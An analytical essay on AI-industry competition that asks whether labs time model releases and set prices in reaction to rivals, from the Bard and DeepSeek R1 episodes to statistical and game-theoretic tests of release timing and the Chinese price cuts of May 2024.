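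At the start of February 2023, Pichai promised investors that Google would release its latest AI technology "very soon". On 6 February he announced the chatbot Bard. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that Bard went first to "trusted testers", with a public release to follow within weeks. On 7 February Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, presented a version of its search engine Bing that used OpenAI's technology.

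Google had good reason to expect something of the sort, because Roose's column had mentioned Microsoft's plans for Bing on 3 February. Pichai announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, but only the timing suggests that he meant to pre-empt Microsoft. His promise to investors shows that an announcement was already close, so Microsoft can't have moved it by more than a few days. An announcement is also much easier to bring forward than a product, and most people still could not use Bard.

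In a public demonstration, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first image of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken one earlier, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. The mistake isn't strong evidence that Google had rushed, because Bard might have made it even after another six months of work. Pichai said in April 2023 that all such models made things up and that nobody had solved the problem. With more time, though, someone might have checked the example. Google's own employees still had questions about Bard in early March, when the product's head told them it was "a collaborative A.I. service" and "not search" (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*).

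Google had the technology for Bard before ChatGPT launched. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that had attracted wide attention in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. Google researchers had also invented the technique underlying ChatGPT. Google had held back because advertising, mostly alongside search results, brought in more than 80 per cent of its revenue, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertisement. A chatbot that made false or offensive statements could also damage Google's reputation in a way it would not damage a small laboratory's.

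Both problems remained after ChatGPT launched, but Google now had more to lose by waiting. Its new decisions were to reassign staff and to offer outsiders a product based on a model it already had.

It is harder to say how much sooner Bard came out as a result. In autumn 2025 Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV reported, but that the version it had in 2022 still had too many problems for Google to put its name to. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, that is roughly when Bard appeared, and the alarm at Google made almost no difference to the date. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, the alarm brought the launch forward by that long. Either way, he had an interest in suggesting that Google had nearly been ready. Given the threat to its advertising, it is quite possible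 that Google would have waited much longer than he implied if ChatGPT had not come out.

### DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 and Kimi K3

Three later launches also seemed to provoke quick replies. The evidence for them ranges from a leaked memo to nothing but dates.

| Supposed reaction | Best evidence | What changed | What would probably have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches ChatGPT after rumours about Claude, 2022 | Unnamed employees, in two reports | Date and choice of model | A chatbot alongside GPT-4 in early 2023 |
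| Google launches Bard after ChatGPT, 2023 | Memo and recording | Staffing, and probably the date | A Google chatbot, at an unknown later date |
| OpenAI speeds up releases after DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Altman's public statement | Possibly some dates, and later an open-weight model | The first release that followed, at about the same time |
| OpenAI declares a "code red" after Gemini 3, 2025 | Memo | Staffing and priorities | GPT-5.2, perhaps somewhat later |
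| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 after Kimi K3, 2026 | Timing alone | Nothing that anyone has shown | Opus 5, at about the same time |

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. It was open-weight, so anyone could download the trained model and run it. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, finds that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science at a small fraction of the price. A week after the release, Altman called R1 impressive in a post on X and said that OpenAI would bring some of its releases forward.

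Executives rarely say so openly that a rival has changed their schedule, but the timing of OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, does not support Altman's statement. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he had announced that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January, when it would have done so without R1. Altman did not say in his post which other releases would move.

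He also had investors to reassure. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, lost 17 per cent of its market value between 24 and 27 January because investors had begun to doubt that good models needed so much expensive hardware. OpenAI depended on investors who believed they did, so a promise of better models soon was useful to the company that week whether or not any release date changed.

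Taboga points to a slower response, in which American companies began to offer their own open-weight models. The best example is GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so GPT-OSS was a change in the kind of product it offered, and the six months since R1 were long enough to prepare it in response. But several other Chinese companies had also released strong open-weight models by then, and OpenAI may have been responding to all of them. Taboga also lists Google's Gemma models, but they are a poor example because Google released the first of them in February 2024, eleven months before R1.

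The next alarm was at OpenAI, after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into its search engine the same day. About two weeks later, on 1 December, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a "code red" memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" (Fortune, 2025). According to a summary by The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*, OpenAI paused its work on advertising, shopping agents, health tools and an assistant called Pulse. Altman also arranged a daily call for the people working on ChatGPT and encouraged other teams to lend them staff.

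The pause in advertising is the most persuasive detail because OpenAI was putting off a new source of income to work on a product that Google was threatening, whereas a company can declare an emergency without giving anything up. OpenAI still planned to sell advertisements on ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, ten days after the memo and about three weeks after Gemini 3. Developers cannot train and test a frontier model in three weeks, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have come before Google's launch. The emergency may have moved the release by days or weeks, or put more people on the final stages. The Information reported that Altman also told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week and was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. If that model was GPT-5.2, it was nearly finished when he declared the emergency, although he may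 already have brought its date forward. There is good evidence that OpenAI rearranged its staff because of Google, but little beyond the order of the dates to show that it released GPT-5.2 for the same reason.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which topped a widely used ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Google also released new models. Some commentators guessed that American labs keep finished models in reserve to release when a competitor gets ahead. Taboga finds that the sequence is consistent with this strategy but that no public evidence confirms it.

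Taboga still counts Opus 5 among the "competitive responses" to K3, but the dates are not enough to show that it was one. Anthropic may have fixed the release date of Opus 5 before it heard of K3. It also had less reason to be alarmed than this account implies. K3 entered the Artificial Analysis ranking in third place, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic already had on sale. Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. But K3 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced, and cost less per token, so Anthropic might well have wanted a better Opus quickly.

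Share prices give another reason for doubt. Two of Moonshot's Chinese competitors, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, lost 35 and 17 per cent of their market value in the days around K3's release. Contracts that let traders bet on Anthropic's future share price fell by less than 2 per cent. If the threat from K3 determined who responded, Zhipu and MiniMax should have been the first to release something new, but the releases that Taboga describes came from Anthropic and Google. When a company launches a model within days of a rival, the timing mainly shows that the model was already nearly ready.

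Gaps between launches can be even shorter. Tech Brew (2026) reports that on 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform for managing AI agents. A few hours later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and less than an hour after that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. An hour is too short to train a model, but a company with a finished model can choose when to release it, and can set the time in advance if it learns of a rival's plans. The companies do look for information about each other's plans. Reuters reported that in 2026 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic pressed their bankers for news of when the other would sell shares.

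### The launches nobody wrote about

All these episodes became known because something happened that looked like a reaction. They can show that labs sometimes react, but not how often.

Suppose AI companies launch 100 models, and 20 of those launches lead rivals to change their plans. Reporters find out about 10 of those 20 and write about them. They also mistakenly report reactions to 5 of the other 80, because a rival happened to release something long planned in the same week. A reader sees 15 stories about reactions. Now suppose 60 of the launches had led rivals to change their plans. If reporters still found out about 10, and were misled by 5 of the other 40, the reader would still see 15 stories, even though reactions were three times as common.

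Reporters look more closely at launches that succeed. Before ChatGPT came out, some OpenAI employees expected a chatbot built on a two-year-old model to bore people. If they had been right, OpenAI's executives would still have released it out of fear of rivals, but no one would have interviewed the staff to find out why. Reporters are also more likely to cover a leaked "code red" memo than a manager quietly moving ten engineers to another team.

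For the same reason, reporters miss real reactions, especially slow ones. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 Amodei had moved Anthropic's researchers towards reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI then put more resources into its own, Codex. Both companies changed what they built, which may matter more than moving a launch by a few days. But the resulting products appear months later, when few people connect them with the launch that prompted the change.

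One way around the problem is to start with the launches and see what followed. Meta released a chatbot called BlenderBot some months before ChatGPT. It flopped, and OpenAI kept to its plan of releasing GPT-4 first. Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days. Roose reports that these failures made some people at OpenAI doubt whether to launch ChatGPT at all, so if they affected the company, they discouraged it from launching.

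It is less certain that Google reacted to DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI released in the summer of 2022 and that drew more than 3 million users. Grant and Metz describe Google assigning employees to build products that could make images, but as part of the upheaval in December, after ChatGPT. Either DALL-E 2 had not been enough to prompt a reaction, or Google had reacted earlier and no one reported it.

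Investors were slow to react to DeepSeek as well. A technical report that DeepSeek published on 27 December 2024 included the figure that later alarmed them, a training cost of about $5.6 million for the model underlying R1. Share prices fell only in late January, after figures on R1's popularity and outside analyses of it had circulated.

In these cases, rivals' responses depended more on how many people noticed a launch than on the launch itself. OpenAI ignored BlenderBot, which had few admirers, but Google reorganised whole departments after ChatGPT gained a million users in five days. The clear exception is the launch of ChatGPT itself, which was OpenAI's reaction to a product the public had never seen. If labs mostly respond to popular launches, a test that gives every launch equal weight will understate how strongly they react. Counting only popular launches would create a different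 problem, because observers often judge a launch's importance partly by how much it seems to have alarmed rivals.

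## Do labs release models after rivals more often than chance would produce?

Counting every launch avoids the bias of relying on the launches reporters wrote about. The best count so far suggests that Anthropic released its strongest models sooner after rivals' models than it would have if it had picked dates at random. But the count covers only eight Anthropic releases, and measuring the gaps or counting rivals' releases slightly differently gives a result that could easily be chance. Labs may also launch close together for reasons other than rivalry.

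### A crowded calendar

The count comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They studied OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every lab and can switch models by changing one line of text. From 437 archived copies of its public rankings and some official data, they built a weekly record of 358 model versions by 41 developers from February 2024 to October 2026. Over that period, traffic rose from 12 billion tokens a week to 164 trillion. They took release dates and test results from Artificial Analysis and combined the test scores into a single scale of capability.

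The marketplace excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and large companies with negotiated contracts, so its customers are the ones who can leave most easily. A typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within about twelve weeks of the end of its first month. Newer versions from rival developers took about four-fifths of what frontier versions lost in a year. So a lab has good reason to care when its rivals launch.

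Labs launch models so often that almost any release comes close to some rival's. Zhang and colleagues followed the leading version from each of four developers and found that each faced between 48 and 74 launches of comparable or better models by other developers, more than one every two weeks. If such launches came at random, at an average of one every two weeks, a lab that picked its own date at random would have a 39 per cent chance of launching within a week after a rival, and a 63 per cent chance of launching within a week before or after one. A reporter could therefore find a suspiciously close rival launch for most releases even if the labs ignored each other.

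The same crowding can distort estimates of a launch's effect on rivals. A version's share of revenue fell by an average of about 23 per cent in the four weeks after a comparable rival release, but it also fell by about 21 per cent in the few four-week periods with no such release nearby, so the first fall cannot simply be attributed to the rival. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped comparing busy periods with quiet ones and instead worked out which versions had gained the share that others lost.

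### One week after a rival

Studying the leading labs requires a narrower class of launches. Zhang and colleagues call a version "frontier" if its capability is in the top tenth of those on sale when it appears. They count 30 frontier releases between February 2024 and May 2026. Anthropic, which earned more on the marketplace than any other developer in 106 of 116 weeks, made eight of them. The median Anthropic release came one week after a rival's frontier release.

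The same figures can be used to estimate how soon after a rival's release a random date would fall. Other developers made the remaining 22 releases over 116 weeks, or 0.19 a week. If those releases fell at random, the chance of a given week containing none is e<sup>−0.19</sup>, or about 83 per cent. A randomly chosen date would therefore have a 17 per cent chance of falling within a week after a rival's release, and the median gap since the latest rival release would be 3.6 weeks.

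However, the marketplace data are weekly, so two models recorded one week apart may have appeared as many as thirteen days apart, the first on a Monday and the second on the Sunday of the following week. If "one week" can cover rival releases from two calendar weeks, the chance rises to about 32 per cent.

The median of eight gaps is halfway between the fourth and fifth shortest, so a median of one week normally means at least five of the eight releases came within a week of a rival's. Four would be enough if the fourth gap was zero and the fifth was two weeks. The table shows how often random dates would produce gaps this short.

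| What "within one week" covers | Chance for each release | Expected number out of eight | Chance of four or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 17% | 1.4 | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Two calendar weeks | 32% | 2.5 | 22% | 7% |

Coincidence is a poor explanation for the result in the first row, but it is quite possible for the second, where 7 per cent would not pass the usual statistical threshold of 5 per cent. The second row seems safer to use, because weekly data cannot distinguish a gap of two days from one of twelve.

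Both rows assume 22 rival releases, but that count is uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, Zhang and colleagues analyse 62 frontier versions that went on sale between March 2024 and April 2026, using what they call the same definition. They also give a rate of eleven a year, which would make about 25 in 116 weeks. If there were 62, and rivals made the same proportion of them, rival releases came at 0.39 a week. A random date would then fall a median of 1.8 weeks after the last rival release, and a gap of one week would hardly be surprising. If there were only 25 releases in total, the result would be more striking than the table suggests.

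The calculation also assumes a constant release rate, but the market was growing quickly. The marketplace record includes 40 versions from the first half of 2024 and 247 from the first half of 2026. Suppose that 6 of the 22 rival releases came in the first 58 weeks and 16 in the last 58, and that Anthropic made 2 of its 8 releases in the first period and 6 in the second. Counting two calendar weeks, the chance of five or more close gaps would then rise from 7 to 12 per cent even if no lab reacted to another, because most of Anthropic's releases would fall in the period when rivals released more often.

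Even if the gaps between releases were much shorter than chance would produce, they would not show which lab was reacting. If a rival hurried to launch before Anthropic, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, Anthropic would appear to be following even though the rival had changed its plans.

### Other reasons to launch together

Launches bunch together across the market as a whole. According to Zhang and colleagues, an average of 0.54 versions in the top quarter for capability appeared each week, but only 24 per cent of weeks had any, so those weeks averaged more than two. If launches had fallen on random dates at the same rate, 42 per cent of weeks would have had at least one. Some of the bunching occurs because developers often release a large model and smaller versions of it on the same day. The rest could come from rivals reacting to each other or from several kinds of common cause.

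Releases can also cluster because of the calendar. Google saves announcements for its developer conference every May, and other companies have their own conferences. In China, people spend a lot of time online around the Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of launches there in early 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5. On this account, labs choose the holiday partly because they know their competitors will. Each lab would then be reacting, in a sense, to the launches it expects from its rivals, but not to launches that have already happened.

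The same paper adds that Western releases "followed in quick succession", citing Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Both came out on 5 February, eleven days before Qwen 3.5, so the paper has the order backwards, which is an easy mistake to make when launches are clustered.

New chips can have a similar effect. Labs that order the same generation of chips from Nvidia may receive them in the same few months, then start and finish training at about the same times as each other. When one lab publishes a useful technique, several others can adopt it at once, and their improved models may come out together some months later.

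The effect of shared research is easiest to see among small developers. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) traced 66,935 modified models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, to 805 "base" models that larger developers had released in 2024. Each base model had more than 80 descendants on average, all released within a year of it. The descendants' release dates cluster because they have the same starting point, and would cluster even if none of their developers knew about the others.

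These developers also had a reason to hurry. Liu and colleagues found that each month of delay after the base model's release was associated with roughly 3 per cent fewer "likes" from users, and release in a week with twice as many competing releases with between 4 and 5 per cent fewer. The first figure may overstate the effect of delay, since later models had also had less time to collect likes by February 2026, when the researchers counted them. If crowding also reduces the attention frontier labs receive, a lab free to choose its date would avoid its rivals' launches, and labs that bunched their releases would need a reason strong enough to outweigh the lost attention. But a frontier lab's launch gets far more publicity than a hobbyist's, so the comparison is loose.

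Regulation can shift release dates by much more than a week. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, compares when 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reached Europe and the United States between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. Of these 68 cases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, above all data-protection law. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

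One of these delays could badly distort a timing test. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on the web in the United States in early March 2024 and in the EU 71 days later, in mid-May, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-4o. A researcher who used European dates would find Anthropic launching its best model within days of OpenAI's launch, although Anthropic had already been selling it in the United States for ten weeks.

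Regulation could also make launches bunch, if several companies were waiting for a regulator to settle the same question and all launched once it did. GovAI suggests that delays became rarer partly because European regulators clarified how the law applied to language models, but doesn't report companies launching together as a result. European rules also seem unlikely to explain much of the timing in the marketplace data, because those data use the date a version first appeared and nearly nine out of ten releases reached the EU without any delay. The comparison uses the American date as its baseline, though, so it would miss anything that held up a launch everywhere at once, as American rules can. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models, Fable and Mythos, in 2026.

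### A game in which rivals take turns

Theory gives another way to judge the one-week gap. Zhang and colleagues built a game with two identical developers to see when each would release. The best capability that research can deliver, which they call the frontier, advances by the same amount every month. Each month, both developers decide simultaneously whether to release a new version that matches the frontier or keep selling the old one. Releasing costs a fixed sum, while waiting costs nothing directly but leaves the old version another month behind. Each developer knows how far behind the other's version is, and their revenue depends on how customers in the marketplace chose between better and worse models.

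Those customers cared a great deal about small differences. Suppose three equally good developers each have 27 per cent of the market, and cheaper open-weight models and other alternatives have the remaining 19 per cent. If one developer moves ahead by three or four months of progress while the others stay level, its share rises to 46 per cent. If it falls behind by the same amount, its share drops to 14 per cent. A developer that spent half its time in each position would average 30 per cent, more than the 27 per cent it would get by always keeping level.

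This is why the two developers in the game take turns. If both release in the same month, both pay the cost and neither gets a lead. A developer that instead waits a month or two after its rival's release can offer a better product than its rival's. It cannot wait much longer, because it loses customers while it waits. Once it releases, its rival is behind and faces the same choice. The table gives the results, with the cost of a release as a percentage of the two developers' yearly market.

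| Cost of a release | Releases per developer per year | Months after rival's last release | Changes of leader per year | Releases per developer if the two colluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 6 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.6% or 0.8% | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 1% to 3% | No stable pattern | – | – | 1.5 to 2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The last column shows how often each developer would release if they acted together to maximise their joint profit. At a cost of 0.6 per cent, two rivals each make four releases a year and two colluders each make three, so rivalry accounts for a quarter of the rivals' releases. (A planner who also counted the benefit to customers would release more often than either.) Rivalry adds much less when releases are expensive. For costs between 1 and 3 per cent, the researchers found no equilibrium of the simple kind they sought, because each developer's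 best plan kept changing in response to the other's.

The low-cost rows best match how often the leading labs release models, since Anthropic made eight frontier releases in 116 weeks, or 3.6 a year. But in those rows each release comes one or two months after the rival's, while Anthropic's median release came one week after. The game advances in monthly steps, so it cannot produce a one-week gap. Most pairs of launches a week apart would fall in the same month, and the game's equilibrium never has two releases in the same month.

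If labs take turns releasing models, their releases should be spread out. Evenly spaced, the 30 frontier releases would have come 3.9 weeks apart. With random dates, the median time from a rival's latest release to the next release would have been 3.6 weeks. The reported gap is shorter than both, so if it is evidence of anything, it is evidence that labs release models close together rather than in turn.

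Same-day launches, such as those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, fit even worse. The Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) puts those two only minutes apart. *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*, published by the news site OODA Loop, describes OpenAI's announcement as timed to coincide with Anthropic's but gives no evidence of how OpenAI knew the time. In the game, which leaves out publicity, launching together would waste money for both players. A real lab might do it to share the headlines, or to stop customers from settling on a rival's model before seeing the lab's own.

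The game also assumes that a developer can release a frontier model whenever it likes. A lab with a finished model in reserve could respond to a rival's release within days, as some commentators suspect American labs of doing, though it would be reacting only in its choice of date. A lab with nothing in reserve would launch when its model was ready, which might also happen to be a week after a rival's release. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page comparing recent models, lists releases by Google DeepMind on 18 November 2025 and by Anthropic six days later. Those dates fit both explanations equally well.

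### What drug companies did

Economists have tested for racing between firms before, with better data than anyone has on AI labs. Drug companies were the textbook example. If only the first firm to patent a medicine makes money from it, a firm whose rival speeds up must speed up too, and together they may spend more than the patent is worth. Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether firms behaved this way in *Racing To Invest*, using confidential figures from ten large companies that did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The figures covered more than 17 years of spending on individual research programmes, such as one for a particular class of blood-pressure drug.

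The main difficulty was common causes, such as a scientific discovery that sets several firms to work on the same kind of drug. Cockburn (1999), a later chapter also called *Racing to Invest*, explains that they identified the 100 most-cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated each as a discovery that might have prompted firms to invest. They could then test whether one firm's spending still followed another's after accounting for these discoveries.

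Cockburn and Henderson found no evidence that firms responded to rivals' research spending. Spending on the same kind of research was weakly correlated across firms, but the correlation disappeared when they added measures of scientific opportunity. They also found no link when they looked only at changes in spending, or at "news", meaning spending that a firm's past would not have predicted. A firm's spending on a programme last year almost completely predicted its spending this year, much as each superpower's budget had followed its own past. This result is harder to explain away than the Cold War one because the figures for each programme would have revealed a firm moving money between programmes in response to a rival.

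Cockburn reports that a company whose competitors were 10 per cent more productive than average, measured in important patents per dollar, was itself about 2 per cent more productive. This is also evidence against a race for a single prize, in which one firm's success should leave less for the rest. Firms seem to have learned from each other's discoveries. AI labs may do so too, in which case a rival's breakthrough could bring a lab's next model forward by making it easier to build, whether or not the lab feels any pressure to compete.

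Cockburn and Henderson did not claim to have ruled out strategy. Some theories of competition predict no correlation. A firm that is far enough behind may give up because it expects the leader to speed up in response to any attempt to catch up. The ten firms may not have been typical, and the study covered only drug discovery, not the trials that follow.

The findings apply only partly to AI. Drug companies tend to fix a programme's budget for three to five years, so research spending is a poor measure of quick reactions. Launch dates are much easier to move. The closest AI equivalent to a programme's budget would be a lab's spending on training runs of a given kind, which labs don't publish.

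Drug launches did get closer together. Towse and Leighton, in the same volume as Cockburn's chapter, studied 100 medicines of 19 types sold in Britain. The second medicine of a type arrived an average of 6.5 years after the first in the 1960s and 2 years after it in the 1990s. Since a new drug takes much longer than two years to develop, the second firm must usually have begun its work before the first drug went on sale. It may have known about the rival's research, but it cannot have started in response to the launch. A frontier model released a week after a rival's raises the same problem, because a model takes much longer than a week to develop.

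### A better test

A good test would start with a lab's intended launch date, recorded before the rival's launch. If a lab plans to release a model on 1 June but releases it on 18 May, after a rival's surprise launch on 10 May, it has released two weeks early and the change needs explaining. Without the plan, nobody can tell whether 18 May was early, late or on time. Labs occasionally announce a date in advance, as OpenAI did with o3-mini shortly before DeepSeek released R1, and in that case the date did not move. A proper sample would require several labs to file their schedules with an outside auditor and let researchers see them after a year or two. Court cases might also reveal old schedules.

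Labs often miss planned release dates for reasons unrelated to rivals, so the test has to compare releases after rivals' surprise launches with releases in normal months. Suppose a lab's models come out five days late on average in normal months, but nine days early after surprise launches. The best estimate is then that the lab reacts by releasing fourteen days sooner. Engineers' optimism about deadlines would affect both averages, so it would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

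The rival's launch has to be a surprise, because a lab that saw it coming would already have adjusted its plan. Share prices offer a rough check on whether a launch was expected. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) gives exact dates and original sources for 29 frontier releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, along with 36 lesser releases by other companies, and measures how shares moved around them. Releases that moved prices sharply were probably news to investors, though a rival lab may have known more.

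DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are obvious candidates for releases that rivals reacted to. Taboga argues that R1 mainly changed investors' views about the cost of building models and the demand for chips, while K3 showed that one more credible supplier was selling at about the same prices as the leading labs. K3 should therefore have led labs to bring forward more launches than R1 did if they do this to protect their sales, and fewer if they do it to reassure investors.

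Until someone has the plans, researchers can at least make the comparison with chance more careful. They could shift all of one lab's exact launch dates forward or back by the same random number of days, up to perhaps two months, while leaving its rivals' dates alone. Repeating this a few thousand times would show how often gaps as short as the real ones arise by accident. This method would preserve the lab's own rhythm and mostly keep busy periods busy, which addresses the two main weaknesses of the calculation above. Leaving out launches near big conferences and holidays would remove some of the shared causes of close release dates.

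It would also help to measure how soon rivals launch models after Anthropic does. If Anthropic waits for rivals and then responds, its launches should come soon after theirs, but theirs should not come especially soon after Anthropic's. The gaps should be short in both directions if a conference or a new chip draws all the labs to the same weeks, but also if every lab reacts to every other. This comparison can therefore support the claim that Anthropic follows its rivals better than it can refute the claim that the labs are racing.

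Eight releases are too few to test whether a lab reacts to its rivals. If the true share of a lab's frontier releases that come within the two-calendar-week span were half, compared with the 32 per cent expected by chance, a researcher would need about 44 releases to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold. At the rate of the past two years, Anthropic alone would take about twelve years to reach that number. All the frontier developers together would take a little over three, but pooling their releases means assuming that they react in the same way. A few dozen planned release dates would be more useful than several years of launches, because each one would show directly whether a lab had changed its plans.

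## Do labs change their prices because of rivals?

Labs sometimes change their prices because of rivals, but the steep fall in the cost of AI is poor evidence of this, because most of the fall comes from new models rather than price cuts on old ones. Prices are still a good place to look for reactions, because a lab can change a price in an afternoon, whereas a new model takes months to train.

News reports use "price cut" for three different things. A lab may lower the list price per token (a unit of text) of a model it already sells. It may also launch a new model that costs less than its predecessor. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds* describes a launch of this kind in November 2025, and customers who stayed with the older Opus still paid the old price. Finally, the quality-adjusted price may fall, which means that a given level of capability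 costs less, whichever model provides it.

### How prices fall when nobody cuts them

Zhang and colleagues, whose marketplace records were used above to study release dates, also tracked prices from February 2024 to October 2026. They estimated that the price of a model with constant capability, speed and other features fell by 71 per cent a year. Yet the list prices of individual versions changed in only 3.5 per cent of the weeks they were on sale, and those of heavily used models rose as often as they fell.

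An invented example shows how both can be true. A lab launches model A in January at $10 per million tokens, model B in July, and model C the following January. All three are equally good, but each costs less than the one before.

| Date | List price of A | Cheapest model as good as A |
|---|---|---|
| January | $10 | $10 (A) |
| July | $10 | $5.40 (B) |
| Following January | $10 | $2.90 (C) |

The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 71 per cent, but the lab has never changed a list price. If it had launched B at a promotional price and raised it a little in the autumn, the only change on record would be an increase. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek did it with V4 Flash in August 2026. When Zhang and colleagues weighted prices by use, the prices of models already on sale rose by about 11 per cent a year, largely because of those two. Without weights, they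 fell by 14 per cent.

Customers also spend part of the saving on better models. The average price they paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given quality fell by 99.3 per cent between early 2023 and late 2025, or a little over 80 per cent a year. It also measures separately how much the best value on offer improved and how far other models caught up with it. If labs had matched the cheapest seller, the typical model should have moved closer to the best value. Instead, it fell further behind in the year to early 2024 and barely kept pace for the rest of 2024. In March 2026 the typical model cost 11.5 times as much as the best value for its quality. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because the method uses two very cheap models, both priced at one cent per million tokens, as its standard. It also treats a model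 half as good as worth half as much, although someone who needs a difficult program written can't use several weak models instead of a strong one.

The demand estimates in Zhang and colleagues may explain why a lab would leave an old model's price alone while rivals took its customers. By their main estimate, halving the price of a model with a small market share would raise its sales by about 60 per cent, so its revenue would fall by about a fifth. They doubt this estimate, since no lab trying to maximise profit would charge so little if demand responded so weakly, and their other methods give stronger responses. At the top of their range, halving the price quadruples sales and doubles revenue. But customers switch slowly. Half of the response takes five and a half weeks, and a frontier model loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks anyway. A more capable model gains far more than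 a cheaper one, since an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies market share by about fifteen.

A lab under pressure therefore has good reason to respond with a new model and to include any price cut in that model's launch price. Labs rarely change a model's list price after launch, so this is only weak evidence that they don't react to rivals. The 71 per cent annual fall in prices is weak evidence that they do, because better chips and methods could produce the same fall even if every lab ignored the others.

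### The price war that did not follow DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which cost about a tenth as much as the leading closed models, according to Taboga. This gave DeepSeek's rivals an obvious reason to cut their prices.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the list prices of the models that DeepSeek undercut most fell relative to those of other models in the eight weeks from 20 January to 16 March 2025. They measured undercutting by how far each model's earlier price exceeded that of V3, the model underlying R1. A relative fall would give a negative coefficient, but the estimate was 0.028, with a standard error of 0.011. Compared with prices at other times, the price of a model that had been ten times as expensive as V3 was therefore about 7 per cent higher in those weeks, relative to the price of a model that had cost the same as V3.

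Expensive models' prices may look high in the window because they fell later, rather than because anyone raised them in response to DeepSeek. The comparison period includes the months after March 2025. For the same reason, the test would understate a lasting cut, but it should still have detected a substantial one. If prices had fallen by a fifth for those eight weeks among models ten times as expensive as V3, and in proportion to their gaps among the others, the coefficient would have been about −0.1.

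The test only compares more expensive models with cheaper ones, so it would miss a cut that every lab made equally. Archived price lists from the marketplace would show such a cut. They record 17 cuts among 246 paid models during the window, five of them to DeepSeek's own models and three to Meta's. Prices changed at a rate of 1.1 times per model per year during the window, compared with 3.7 in the rest of the record. The rate for the rest of the record is high partly because changes became much more frequent in 2026, but even in 2024 it was 1.8.

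A few sellers may have reacted, but there was no general price war. Among 172 listed models on sale both the month before the window and the month after it, prices fell by an average of 9 per cent for the quarter of models with the largest price gap to V3, and rose by an average of 5 per cent for the quarter with the smallest gap. There were so few cuts in total that a handful of large ones probably produced the 9 per cent average.

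The test does not cover cheaper successors. A model launched in February 2025 had no earlier price to compare with V3's, so it could not be included, even if its developer had halved the planned launch price because of R1. The test would also miss private discounts to large customers, cuts made after mid-March, and cuts made before 20 January by labs that had noticed V3 when it went on sale in December.

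### China in May 2024 and OpenAI's o3

The Chinese price cuts of May 2024 look much more like a chain of reactions. DeepSeek launched an earlier model, V2, on 6 May. It charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends) and 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model writes). On 15 May ByteDance offered its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan for input. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of one existing model by 97 per cent, to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Tencent announced cuts on 22 May.

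Falling costs cannot explain that sequence. Three companies are very unlikely to have found savings of that size within two days of each other, and no saving brings the cost of running a model to zero. The cuts also applied to models already on sale, so their timing didn't depend on when a new model was ready. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all sell cloud computing, and may have accepted losses on models to win customers for it. That would explain how they could afford such large cuts, but not why they all made them in the same week.

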